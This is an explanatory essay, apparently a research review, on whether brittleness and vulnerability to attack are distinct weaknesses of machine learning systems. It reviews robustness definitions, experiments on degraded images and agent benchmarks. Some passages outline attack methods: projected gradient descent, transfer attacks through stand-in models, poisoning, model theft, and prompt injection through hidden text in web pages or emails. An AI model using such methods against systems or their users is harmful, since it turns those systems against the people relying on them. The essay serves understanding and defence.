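# Are attack vulnerability and brittleness distinct properties of machine learning systems?

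## What do brittleness and vulnerability to attack mean?

Brittleness and vulnerability to attack are weaknesses of machine learning systems, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A brittle system works well within some bounds and fails readily outside them. A system is vulnerable to attack if someone who wants it to fail, or to misbehave in a chosen way, can easily make it do so. Some researchers define brittleness in terms of vulnerability to attack, but Lohn (2020) argued in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that the two are partly separate.

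Whether brittleness and vulnerability to attack are distinct affects how a machine learning system should be tested. If they are the same weakness, a model that copes with fog and dirty lenses is also partly protected against deliberate attacks, and testing it in fog provides evidence of how well it would resist them. If they are different, testers need a separate set of tests for each and may have two sets of faults to fix.

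### Models, data and attackers

A trained model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. In the simplest case, developers collect examples with known answers, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's answers match the known ones on most examples. The developers keep some examples out of training and measure the model's error rate on those. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) explains that this test error is a good estimate of future errors only if future inputs come from a similar distribution, where a distribution assigns probabilities to all possible inputs.

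Researchers call inputs from the same source as the training data in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it out-of-distribution. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that matched certified ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many photographs taken in clinics in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Researchers differ on how unlike the training data an input must be to count as out-of-distribution. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) at one point reserve the term for data from a fundamentally different domain and call unusual data from a familiar domain merely shifted. Lohn uses the term for both, even for slightly blurred photographs. Strictly, the term fits a batch of inputs better than a single input, because the training data might well have included one dark photograph but would not have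 included a thousand in a row.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben and Grote mention noise, invisible to a human, that makes a model label moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. The alteration can also be visible. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) cites the notorious case of a small sticker that makes some models mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. If the model is a neural network, as in most current systems, an attacker can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the model's error, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat, while keeping the total change under some limit. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Developers can use such attacks in adversarial training, where they attack the model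 while it learns and train it on the results.

The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular answer, a distinction Ben Braiek and Khomh draw between fooling a model and steering its prediction. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can do the pixel calculation exactly. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and receive outputs, as a paying customer can. Black-box access can still be enough because, as Freiesleben and Grote note, adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. The attacker can build a stand-in model, attack it, and send whatever works to the real target.

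Attacks also differ in what the attacker does. In evasion, which includes adversarial examples, the attacker alters the input when the model is in use. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to plant weak spots in the model. In theft, the attacker leaves the model's behaviour unchanged and collects its answers, either to build a copy or to recover private records from the training data. Prompt injection arose with language models. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. This resembles evasion, but the input is not just "slightly altered", since the hidden text may be a whole paragraph long.

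Testers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, for a given threat model. The rate means little without the threat model, because an attacker with the network's parameters and a thousand tries may nearly always succeed where one without the parameters and with a single try would hardly ever succeed.

### What counts as brittle

"Brittle" has no agreed technical meaning. Lohn takes it to imply both that a component works very well within some bounds and that it "breaks readily when those bounds are exceeded". A classifier that is wrong half the time on everything is bad, but nobody would call it brittle, because it doesn't work very well anywhere. Lohn doubts that deep neural networks meet either condition. He calls vulnerability to attack "a partially separated issue from certification". Certification is the process by which an authority accepts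 a system for critical use, often with a safety integrity level, a grade that corresponds to a tolerable failure rate. Draining a car's brake fluid is trivial, but nobody calls cars brittle for it. Law and ethics also help deal with attackers, alongside robust design and testing.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, the systems engineer Woods (2018) describes brittleness as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system beyond its boundaries. Every system has boundaries because resources are finite, so having them is not a defect. The boundary is more of a zone than a line. It can be crisp or blurred, it moves, and the people responsible for the system easily become overconfident about where it lies. Woods calls the opposite of brittleness graceful extensibility, as when an emergency department copes with a mass casualty event by finding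 new resources and changing its priorities.

In *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, Woods dates the concern about autonomous systems to 1987 and complains that others have played it down because they believed the next advance in AI would remove it. The theory of graceful extensibility is an awkward fit for a trained model with frozen parameters, though, because such a model has no means of extending itself. Any graceful extensibility has to come from the people and fallback systems around it.

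Woods gives no formula for how fast performance has to fall, but Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh had already attempted one in 1999. *Brittle System Analysis* borrows from materials science and defines brittleness as hardness divided by ductility, where hardness is the level of performance within tolerance and ductility is the level outside it. On that definition, a model with 90% accuracy within tolerance and an average of 60% outside it scores 1.5. If its accuracy within tolerance rises to 99% and the average outside stays the same, its brittleness rises to 1.65, even though it has not got worse at anything. This fits the ordinary idea that brittleness is a contrast between how well something performs within its limits and how well it performs beyond them. The main drawback is that the ratio doesn't measure how steeply performance falls, which is what Bush and colleagues set out to capture. A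 model that drops to 60% at once and stays there gets the same score as one that declines evenly from 90% to 30%.

Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, instead call a model brittle if it has any adversarial example. Under this definition, any model open to evasion is brittle, so Lohn's separation fails. The definition is too broad, though, since Izza and Marques-Silva themselves prove that no classifier on real-valued inputs is robust everywhere unless it gives every input the same answer. For any other such classifier, however small a distance one picks, some two inputs within that distance of each other get different answers.

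Izza and Marques-Silva give the example of a classifier that takes a single number as input and switches from class 0 to class 1 at about 0.6946. The nearest training example to the switch is 0.7, where it takes a step of about 0.0054 to change the answer. A tester who tried only the training examples would therefore conclude that the model is robust to any smaller step. But at the switching point, an arbitrarily small step can change the answer. Izza and Marques-Silva also ran a search program on five neural networks, with a limit of one hour per search. In three of them, it found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently, at distances as small as 0.001. It ran out of time on the other two.

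By this standard every useful classifier is brittle, so the term no longer distinguishes good classifiers from bad ones. This is partly because the formal definition counts any change of answer, whether or not the change is correct. For example, a program that sorts people into minors and adults should change its answer when a person turns 18.

Hornischer uses logic to reach a similar result about robustness. Suppose a behaviour counts as robust only if, whenever a model shows it on one input, the model also shows it on every input within some fixed distance. Take one picture that the model classifies as a 2 and another that it does not, and morph the first into the second in steps smaller than that distance. If the behaviour is robust, the model must still answer "2" after the first step, then after the second, and so on to the last picture, which contradicts the assumption that it classifies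 that picture differently. So a behaviour can be robust only if the model shows it always or never. This version of the argument needs every picture along the way to be a realistic input, which is open to doubt. Hornischer's main theorem drops that assumption but adds others. Hornischer also considers letting the distance vary from input to input, which makes the definition too weak, and defining robustness in terms of probability, which looks more promising.

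Freiesleben and Grote treat "robust" as an incomplete word. Something, the target, is robust against changes in something else, the modifier, over a stated range of changes (the domain) and up to a stated loss (the tolerance). In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M=m)) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in the domain,}$$

which means that forcing $M$ to take the value $m$ never moves $T$ by more than the tolerance $\alpha$. The right tolerance depends on the use. A model that supports clinical decisions needs a stricter one than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

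Both weaknesses fit this scheme fairly well. The target is the model's accuracy in use, and the modifier is the distribution of inputs it receives. For brittleness under natural conditions, the domain contains changes such as new X-ray machines and a different mix of patients. For evasion, it contains whatever the attacker can do to an input. Poisoning has a different modifier, the training data. Theft does not fit with accuracy as the target, because it does not lower the model's accuracy. On this account, brittleness and vulnerability to evasion are the same kind of failure over different domains, but the scheme does not guarantee that a model robust over one domain is robust over another.

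### Two robustness formulas

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made the comparison exact by writing both kinds of robustness in terms of one object. This is the error set $E$, which contains every input on which the model gives a wrong answer. Let $p$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs and $q$ a distribution of degraded ones, for example photographs with random noise on every pixel. Corruption robustness is the probability that the model still handles a degraded input correctly:

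$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,].$$

For adversarial robustness, let $d(x, E)$ be the distance from an input $x$ to the nearest error. Then fix a distance $\varepsilon$ and take the probability that no error lies within it:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x, E) > \varepsilon\,].$$

Both formulas are probabilities that average over inputs, but they differ in what a single photograph contributes to the average. In the first, it contributes the fraction of its noisy copies that the model gets right, so the result depends on how much of the surrounding space the error set fills. In the second, it contributes 1 if its neighbourhood contains no errors and 0 otherwise, so the result depends on the distance to the nearest error, however small the error region is.

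Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness can differ greatly, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose noise can turn a photograph into any of a million copies with equal probability, all of them within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the model errs on exactly one. The photograph then contributes 0.999999 to corruption robustness and nothing to adversarial robustness. Now suppose instead that the model is right on everything within $\varepsilon$ of the photograph and wrong on everything beyond, and that the noise is strong enough to put nearly every copy beyond that distance. Adversarial robustness is then perfect and corruption robustness is close to zero. Noise this strong is less unusual than it may seem, because small random changes to thousands of pixels add up, so a noisy copy usually lies much farther from the original than an attacker's altered copy does. However, Ford and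 colleagues argue that the error sets of trained networks mostly do not have such shapes.

The formulas depend on an assumption about labels and a choice of distance measure. Ford and colleagues assume that degrading an image never changes its correct label. This removes the eighteenth-birthday problem, because a change of answer counts only when the new answer is wrong. For images, the distance is usually the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values, or the largest change to any one pixel. Text has no obvious equivalent, but Hornischer suggests counting two prompts as near if they are synonymous.

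Each formula is also narrower than the property it represents. Adversarial robustness covers evasion by small changes and leaves out poisoning, theft and most prompt injection. Corruption robustness is a single number for a single $q$, whereas brittleness in Lohn's sense depends on how that number changes as a corruption becomes more severe. Let $q_s$ be the distribution of inputs at severity $s$ of some corruption, with $q_0 = p$. A model is brittle if its corruption robustness is close to 1 at $s = 0$ and drops quickly once $s$ passes some bound. A model whose robustness declines slowly is not brittle, even if it scores badly under heavy noise.

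Lohn's separation of attacks from certification seems to conflict with the passage just before it, where Lohn calls the study of adversarial examples "in effect a subset" of out-of-distribution robustness, distinguished by its context (an intentional attack) and its techniques (changes too small to notice). If adversarial examples are out-of-distribution inputs, then a model that fails on nearly all of them fails readily outside its bounds, which is half of what brittleness means.

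The two remarks are consistent only because Lohn says "partially". The two properties overlap in adversarial examples, but much of attack vulnerability lies outside that overlap, since an attacker can steal a model using ordinary queries. Whether a model that fails on adversarial examples is also brittle depends on the word "readily". A model can work well under nearly all the changes that weather or a worn camera would make to its inputs and still fail under the few changes an attacker would look for. Lohn's definition does not specify how many kinds of change must cause failure for a model to count as brittle.

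### Four ways to be distinct

Two properties can be distinct in one respect and not in another, and the dispute over brittleness and attacks involves at least four.

Brittleness and vulnerability to attack are distinct in definition if some possible system could have one without the other. The formulas for corruption robustness and adversarial robustness easily meet this condition, as the million-copies case shows. Under Izza and Marques-Silva's definition, however, any model open to evasion is brittle. Distinctness in definition is the easiest kind to establish, because anyone can get it by choosing definitions, and it implies very little about the systems people build.

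It is harder to show that brittleness and vulnerability to attack have distinct causes. Although they are defined differently, both may come from the same feature of a model. Ford and colleagues call errors in noise and adversarial examples manifestations of a single phenomenon. Freiesleben and Grote report a dominant interpretation that also suggests a shared cause: models learn to use every pattern that helps prediction, including patterns that mean nothing to a human, and attackers manipulate those. Such patterns may also disappear when the model moves to a new hospital. But attacks have one cause that bad weather lacks, because an attacker responds to the defence, while snow, as Lohn remarks, will not change how it falls to confuse a classifier.

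Corruption robustness and adversarial robustness are measured by different procedures, but what matters in measurement is whether a good score on one test predicts a good score on the other. To estimate corruption robustness, a tester draws degraded inputs at random, counts the errors, and calculates the margin of uncertainty with ordinary statistics. To estimate adversarial robustness, the tester has to search for the nearest error. Ford and colleagues could not compute that distance exactly for their networks, so they reported the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. A closer error may always exist, so this kind of measurement tends to overstate adversarial robustness, and weaker attacks overstate it more. The two scores might still rise and fall together across models, and only experiments can show whether they do.

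The last respect in which the two weaknesses may differ is their remedy. If the same repair cures both, a developer has little reason to distinguish them, even if their definitions differ. Some remedies apply to only one. The threat of prison, for example, may deter a saboteur but does not help a system cope with fog. Lohn's claim is mostly about remedies. It concerns certification, is qualified by "in a practical sense for many systems", and rests partly on the existence of legal and ethical frameworks for dealing with attacks. The comparison with the car goes further, because it separates vulnerability from brittleness itself.

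## How brittle are machine learning systems?

A tester measures brittleness by taking inputs that a model handles well, degrading them step by step, and plotting accuracy at each step to see whether it drops steeply or gradually. For an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out tasks, the tester can instead degrade the surroundings, for example by making the tools fail.

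A steep drop in performance counts as brittleness only if it happens outside the model's bounds, so someone has to specify those bounds. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it includes a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. They add that the evidence is no longer valid once someone changes the model, its data sources or its tools.

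The scale used to measure the degradation matters too, because the same results can look gradual on one scale and sudden on another. Suppose a model loses one point of accuracy for every 1% of a photograph that a grey square covers. Accuracy falls in a straight line when plotted against the covered area, but when plotted against the length of the square's side, it barely moves at first and then falls steeply, because doubling the side quadruples the area. Lohn warns readers about this effect in one of his graphs. Comparing different degradations is even harder, since testers measure blur in pixels and some kinds of noise in probabilities, and the fifth level of one need not be as severe as the fifth level of the other.

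Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose a common scale based on how hard people find each degradation. They convert people's accuracy $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and calculate

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ is the average log-odds on degraded images, $\bar{l}_u$ the average on undistorted ones, and $s_u$ the standard deviation of the undistorted scores. For example, if the average log-odds correspond to 95% accuracy on clean photographs and 80% on blurred ones, and $s_u$ is 0.5, then $\Delta$ is about −3.1. A noise level that also scores −3.1 is as hard for people as that blur. This makes it possible to ask whether machines fail sooner than people do, but it doesn't tell a certifier how often a camera will encounter such images, which Lohn considers more important.

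### Lohn's experiments

In 2020, Lohn tested five standard networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50), without retraining them, on degraded versions of 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. He degraded the photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths, using three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch that hid part of the picture, and many small patches with about the same total area.

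The curves differed in shape. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches did more damage than a single large one. The two VGG networks were comparatively robust to changes in brightness. Inception and Xception were comparatively robust to noise, but Inception did badly on brightness. Lohn concluded that performance "falls off only gradually" as inputs move away from the training data, although he wrote that the fall was sometimes more sudden.

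He also concluded that the decline was "not so starkly different from humans", but he did not test any humans on these images. He said this would have required a large-scale study, which he thought premature for networks that nobody had designed to handle degraded images.

Another problem is that Lohn did not use the same rule to set the strength of every degradation. For most, he set the top of the range at a level that was substantial but not entirely debilitating for people. Speckle noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, were harder for the networks than for people, so for these he chose a range that was easier for people. He discloses this, but he thereby shortened the range for two degradations on which the networks compared worst with people. The curves for these two would probably have ended lower if he had used the same rule throughout. Noise also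 matters for the wider dispute, because Ford and colleagues link errors in noise to attacks.

Lohn did have human figures for speech. Deep Speech 2's developers had tested both their speech recognition system and people on ten sets of recordings. They reported the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words that the system or person got wrong. The table gives the results for six of the ten sets, as Lohn reproduces them.

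| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Read newspaper text (1992 test set) | 3.10% | 5.03% |
| Read speech, clean (LibriSpeech) | 5.15% | 5.83% |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% |
| Real background noise | 21.59% | 11.84% |
| Simulated background noise | 42.55% | 31.33% |

Lohn accepts that the system was less robust than people to accents and noise, but interprets the figures as showing a gradual decline comparable in size to the human one. "Comparable" overstates the similarity, since between the read newspaper text and the real background noise, the system's error rate rose by 18.5 percentage points and the human rate by 6.8. The system did better than people on the easy recordings but made nearly twice as many errors in real noise, which is a mild version of the contrast that "brittle" describes.

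It is also hard to establish from this table that the decline in performance is "gradual". The ten sets are separate collections of recordings, not steps on one scale, so they can't show where performance starts to fall or how steeply. Lohn adds that the training data may have contained similar accents and noise, in which case some of these recordings were within the system's bounds.

### Cummings's case for brittleness

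The engineer Missy Cummings takes the opposite view in *Rethinking the maturity of artificial intelligence in safety-critical settings*. She calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Lohn's definition concerns how fast performance falls beyond the bounds, while hers also concerns how narrow the bounds are. A model whose accuracy declines slowly, but starts declining in even light snow, could be brittle by her definition but not by his.

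Cummings's examples come mostly from driving. Snow covering part of a lane marking or a branch in front of a traffic sign can confuse a driverless car's vision system. The system may also fail to recognise a motorcycle lying on the road after an accident. She notes that computer vision problems have been cited as contributing factors in fatal Tesla crashes and in the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car.

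Cummings argues that these failures occur because machine learning reasons only from the bottom up, building a picture of the world from sensor data. People also reason from the top down, using expectations to fill in what their senses miss, as when a driver infers where a lane marking runs under the snow. Bottom-up reasoning is enough to keep a car in its lane on a sunny day, but top-down reasoning matters more as the situation becomes more uncertain.

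If she is right, collecting more examples will not solve the problem, because there will always be another unusual scene. She calls this approach "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". In one of her cases, a lorry driver backed up slowly to get more room and expected the vehicle behind to back up too, as a human driver would. It was a driverless shuttle that had no rule for the situation and could not reverse, and the two collided. No test that degrades images step by step would have revealed this fault, since the shuttle's cameras may have been working perfectly.

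Her case is weaker because she gives examples but no failure rates. The accidents she lists show that systems fail outside their bounds, which nobody disputes, but not how often they fail or how quickly performance drops.

Lohn and Cummings can also both be right about the same system, because Lohn reports averages and Cummings describes single scenes. A network might classify each of 1,000 photographs correctly up to some level of blur and wrongly beyond it. If these breaking points are spread evenly over ten levels, average accuracy falls by ten percentage points per level, even though each photograph goes from right to wrong in one step. A smooth decline in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a car's vision system will give any warning before it fails at a particular stop sign. Snowfall also affects every frame a car's camera takes, so the errors may come all at once rather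 than scattered through the year.

Cummings also counts attacks as evidence of brittleness. She cites a sticker attack on a stop sign and one that changed an algorithm's answer by altering a single pixel. Lohn uses the comparison with the car to argue against inferring brittleness from attacks. Cummings's argument doesn't depend on that inference, since her examples of the snow, the branch and the shuttle involve no attacker.

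### Comparisons with people

Some of the human data missing from Lohn's image experiment already existed. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) showed degraded images to people in a laboratory and to three networks, including VGG-19, which Lohn also used. They tested twelve kinds of degradation, usually with five or six observers for each, in 82,880 trials in all. The observers saw each image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair. The researchers kept the exposure short so that people, like the networks, would have to rely on a single quick pass of visual processing.

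People and networks did about equally well when only the colour of the images changed. People were more robust to all the other changes, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for blur, rotation and random noise. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers over all 16 categories, while each network increasingly assigned images to just a few. For example, ResNet-152 classified almost every image with strong noise as a bottle.

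Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks directly on degraded images, which produced the clearest case of brittleness in this literature. A network trained on one kind of noise outperformed people on that kind. But when they trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise and tested it on uniform noise, which shifts the brightness of each pixel by a random amount, its accuracy fell to chance, about 6%. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. This network meets both of Lohn's conditions, because it works very well within its bounds and fails completely just outside them. However, nobody would deploy a network trained only on images with salt-and-pepper noise.

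Three years later the gap had narrowed considerably. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets. More training data helped most. The standard networks had learned from about a million images, and some of the best from 14 million to 940 million. This counts against Cummings's doubts about collecting more examples, at least for recognising objects in photographs.

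It is less clear that the newer models are less brittle. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that huge web image collections already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A model trained on them may do well on a blur test simply because blur is now in-distribution. In that case, as Cummings's argument predicts, the extra data has widened the range of inputs the model can handle, but its performance could still drop just as steeply outside that range.

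To find out, Li and colleagues invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who had two and a half seconds to look at each image. Most models did much worse than on the older distortions, and performance varied widely between models, but the best ones matched or beat the best human observers. For these models at least, training on more data seems to have brought some robustness to distortions they had not encountered, not just to familiar ones such as blur.

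People and models can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Xu and colleagues applied their human-based scale to data that Geirhos and colleagues collected in 2021. As images got harder, models' accuracy broadly followed the decline in people's, which supports Lohn's guess about the shape of that decline, although people often did better under heavy blur. But no model's mistakes resembled people's as closely as one person's mistakes resembled another's. This matters for safety because a supervisor who relies on their own sense of which scenes are difficult will sometimes misjudge when to intervene.

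Robustness in one respect is also a poor predictor of robustness in another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford study of more than 500 image models on three tasks, including recognising animals and classifying cancer in medical images. Almost every change to training improved only one of five measures of reliability. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped with data that differed a little from the originals, but did not clearly help with very different data. The main exception was pre-training, in which developers first train a model on a large, loosely related task and then adapt it. Pre-training improved all the reliability measures but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data.

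### Steep drops in a few directions

The robustness of vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, can be uneven. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models in *VLM-RobustBench*, all of modest size with openly available weights. They used 133 settings, made up of 42 kinds of image degradation at three strengths each and seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. Their main comparison covers nine of the models, which answered between 85% and 91% of questions correctly with clean images on the more visual of the two question sets.

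Most settings did little harm. At the lowest strength, around 65% to 90% of the degradations lowered a model's score by at most one percentage point. But a few lowered it by up to 34 points, and a person could not easily have guessed which. Models lost 1.6 points on average under strong darkening, but 8.1 under a mild "glass blur", which makes a picture look as if it were behind frosted glass. Turning the picture upside down did more damage than 39 of the 42 degradations did at full strength. The most harmful changes were mainly ones that moved or resampled pixels, such as enlarging or warping the image.

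The most robust models lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in only five of the 133 settings. A tester who picked ten settings at random would miss all five about two times in three and report that performance declines gently. Lohn's ten degradations were all plausible, but they included no rotation, warping or resampling, so he could not have found a weakness of this kind. Whether five bad settings out of 133 make a model brittle depends on how often those settings occur in use. Upside-down pictures are rare on a road, but a program that enlarges images before passing them to the model might do so every time.

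### Agents

Agents can fail in more ways than image classifiers because they depend on tools, data formats and user instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service requests using a booking database, and they kept only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors.

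Each agent attempted each task five times, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next under the same conditions. This happened often, including with the newest models. This inconsistency is a form of unreliability but not brittleness, because the agent stayed within its bounds.

To score robustness, Rabanser and colleagues changed something about the task or its surroundings, measured accuracy again, and divided:

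$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{baseline accuracy}},\; 1\right).$$

Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks with the original instructions and 68% when someone rewords them. Its score is 68/80 = 0.85, so it kept 85% of its original performance. If it had completed 84% of the reworded tasks, the ratio would be 1.05, and the cap would reduce it to 1.

Dividing by the baseline separates robustness from ability. An agent that drops from 20% to 17% also scores 0.85, and one that stays at 5% scores 1. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the baseline, since an agent that hardly ever succeeds isn't robust in any useful sense. The cap also lowers scores slightly, because accuracy varies a little by chance even when a change has no real effect, and the formula counts the decreases but not the increases. Because the main results test each kind of change at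 only one strength, the score can't show whether accuracy drops suddenly or gradually as the change gets stronger.

To test how agents handle tool faults, Rabanser and colleagues introduced problems such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of tool calls. Most agents scored close to 1. However, the test was milder than the 20% rate suggests, because in the published procedure the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent receives an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and only about 2% of all calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about four tasks out of five.

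Format changes also did little damage. The researchers renamed data fields, wrote 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and added a layer of structure around the database's replies, and most agents again scored near the top. Rabanser and colleagues caution that agents face other changes in practice. For example, they did not test replacing a tool with a new version that works differently.

Models had more trouble with reworded instructions. For each task, a language model wrote five versions that kept the meaning but imitated a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. Scores varied widely between models, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost much of their accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an airline agent, as in τ-bench, has only a few valid actions,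 so a slight misreading often does no harm. On an open-ended question, the same misreading can start a different web search, and the error grows with each step.

It is strange that agents handle broken tools better than casually worded requests, though the gentle fault test may explain part of the difference. If the result holds, agents reliably handle such a narrow range of wording that an ordinary user can go outside it by accident. Rabanser and colleagues tested natural variation and accidental faults but not attacks, so an agent could score 1 on all three tests and still follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web page.

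## Do errors in random noise imply that an attack exists nearby?

In one simple case, an image classifier's error rate in random noise determines exactly how far away the nearest successful attack is. Ford and colleagues argue that trained networks resemble this case closely enough for errors in noise and vulnerability to attack to count as one weakness. This is the strongest theoretical argument against Lohn's separation of the two, and researchers can test its formula.

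### A flat boundary

In the simple case, a linear model chooses between two answers, and its errors all lie on one side of a flat boundary. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a point with 3,072 coordinates, with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Suppose the model correctly classifies a photograph $x_0$ at distance $d$ from the boundary. Gaussian noise added to $x_0$ shifts each coordinate independently by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

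Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement never crosses it. However many coordinates there are, that part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. A noisy copy is an error when this part exceeds $d$, so the error rate is

$$\mu = \mathbb{P}[\sigma Z > d] = \Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that it falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

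$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

In the example that Ford and colleagues use, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors 1% of the time. $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about $2.33\sigma$, or 0.23, away. Typical noise is more than 20 times longer than that, because small independent shifts in 3,072 coordinates add up to a length of about $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54. With only three coordinates, typical noise would have a length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

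For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already proved that robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to attack by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of coordinates. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the theory to nonlinear classifiers and called the effect a "blessing of dimensionality", since a model can withstand random noise even on inputs very close to its boundary. The effect does not protect the model from an attacker who searches for that boundary.

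The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the highest error rate in noise that a given distance to the boundary allows. If a developer wants no error within 0.5 of a photograph, then at $\sigma = 0.1$ the boundary must be at least five standard deviations away, so the error rate in noise can be at most $\Phi(-5)$, about 3 in 10 million. Trained networks have much higher error rates. Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise of this strength on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Even then, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000.

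### Trained networks

The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so whether the formula applies has to be tested by experiment. Ford and colleagues tested five networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with ordinary training, some trained on noisy images and one with adversarial training. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time. They then used projected gradient descent to find the nearest error they could. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times the noise level.

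Most of the results were close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are no closer than expected, given how often the networks fail in noise, and that explaining them doesn't require a strangely shaped boundary.

The match is less exact for single images, since each point on the graphs is the median of 50. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the attack found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts a poodle error at 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to pick any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary were flat, about 38% of the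 noisy copies would have been classified as indris. A tester who uses the formula therefore has to count every kind of error, because the rate of the rarest kind doesn't predict the distance to the nearest error.

One clear exception was an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It resisted small changes but was less accurate in noise than an ordinary network, at 78.2% against 96.9% for $\sigma = 0.3$. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes and makes the boundary far from flat. So the link between errors in noise and nearby attacks can fail in a trained system. But rounding suits MNIST unusually well, because nearly all of its pixels are already black or white.

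### A theorem about noisy images

Part of the argument doesn't depend on the shape of the boundary at all. Of all the shapes in a plane with a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a similar theorem about random noise. Of all the error sets that contain a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies, the one with the fewest copies close to it is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. For noise $q$ around $x_0$ and any distance $\varepsilon \ge 0$,

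$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}\,[\,d(x,E) \le \varepsilon\,] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\right).$$

If $\mu$ is below one half, the right-hand side reaches one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this value. For any network with an error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies have an error within 0.23.

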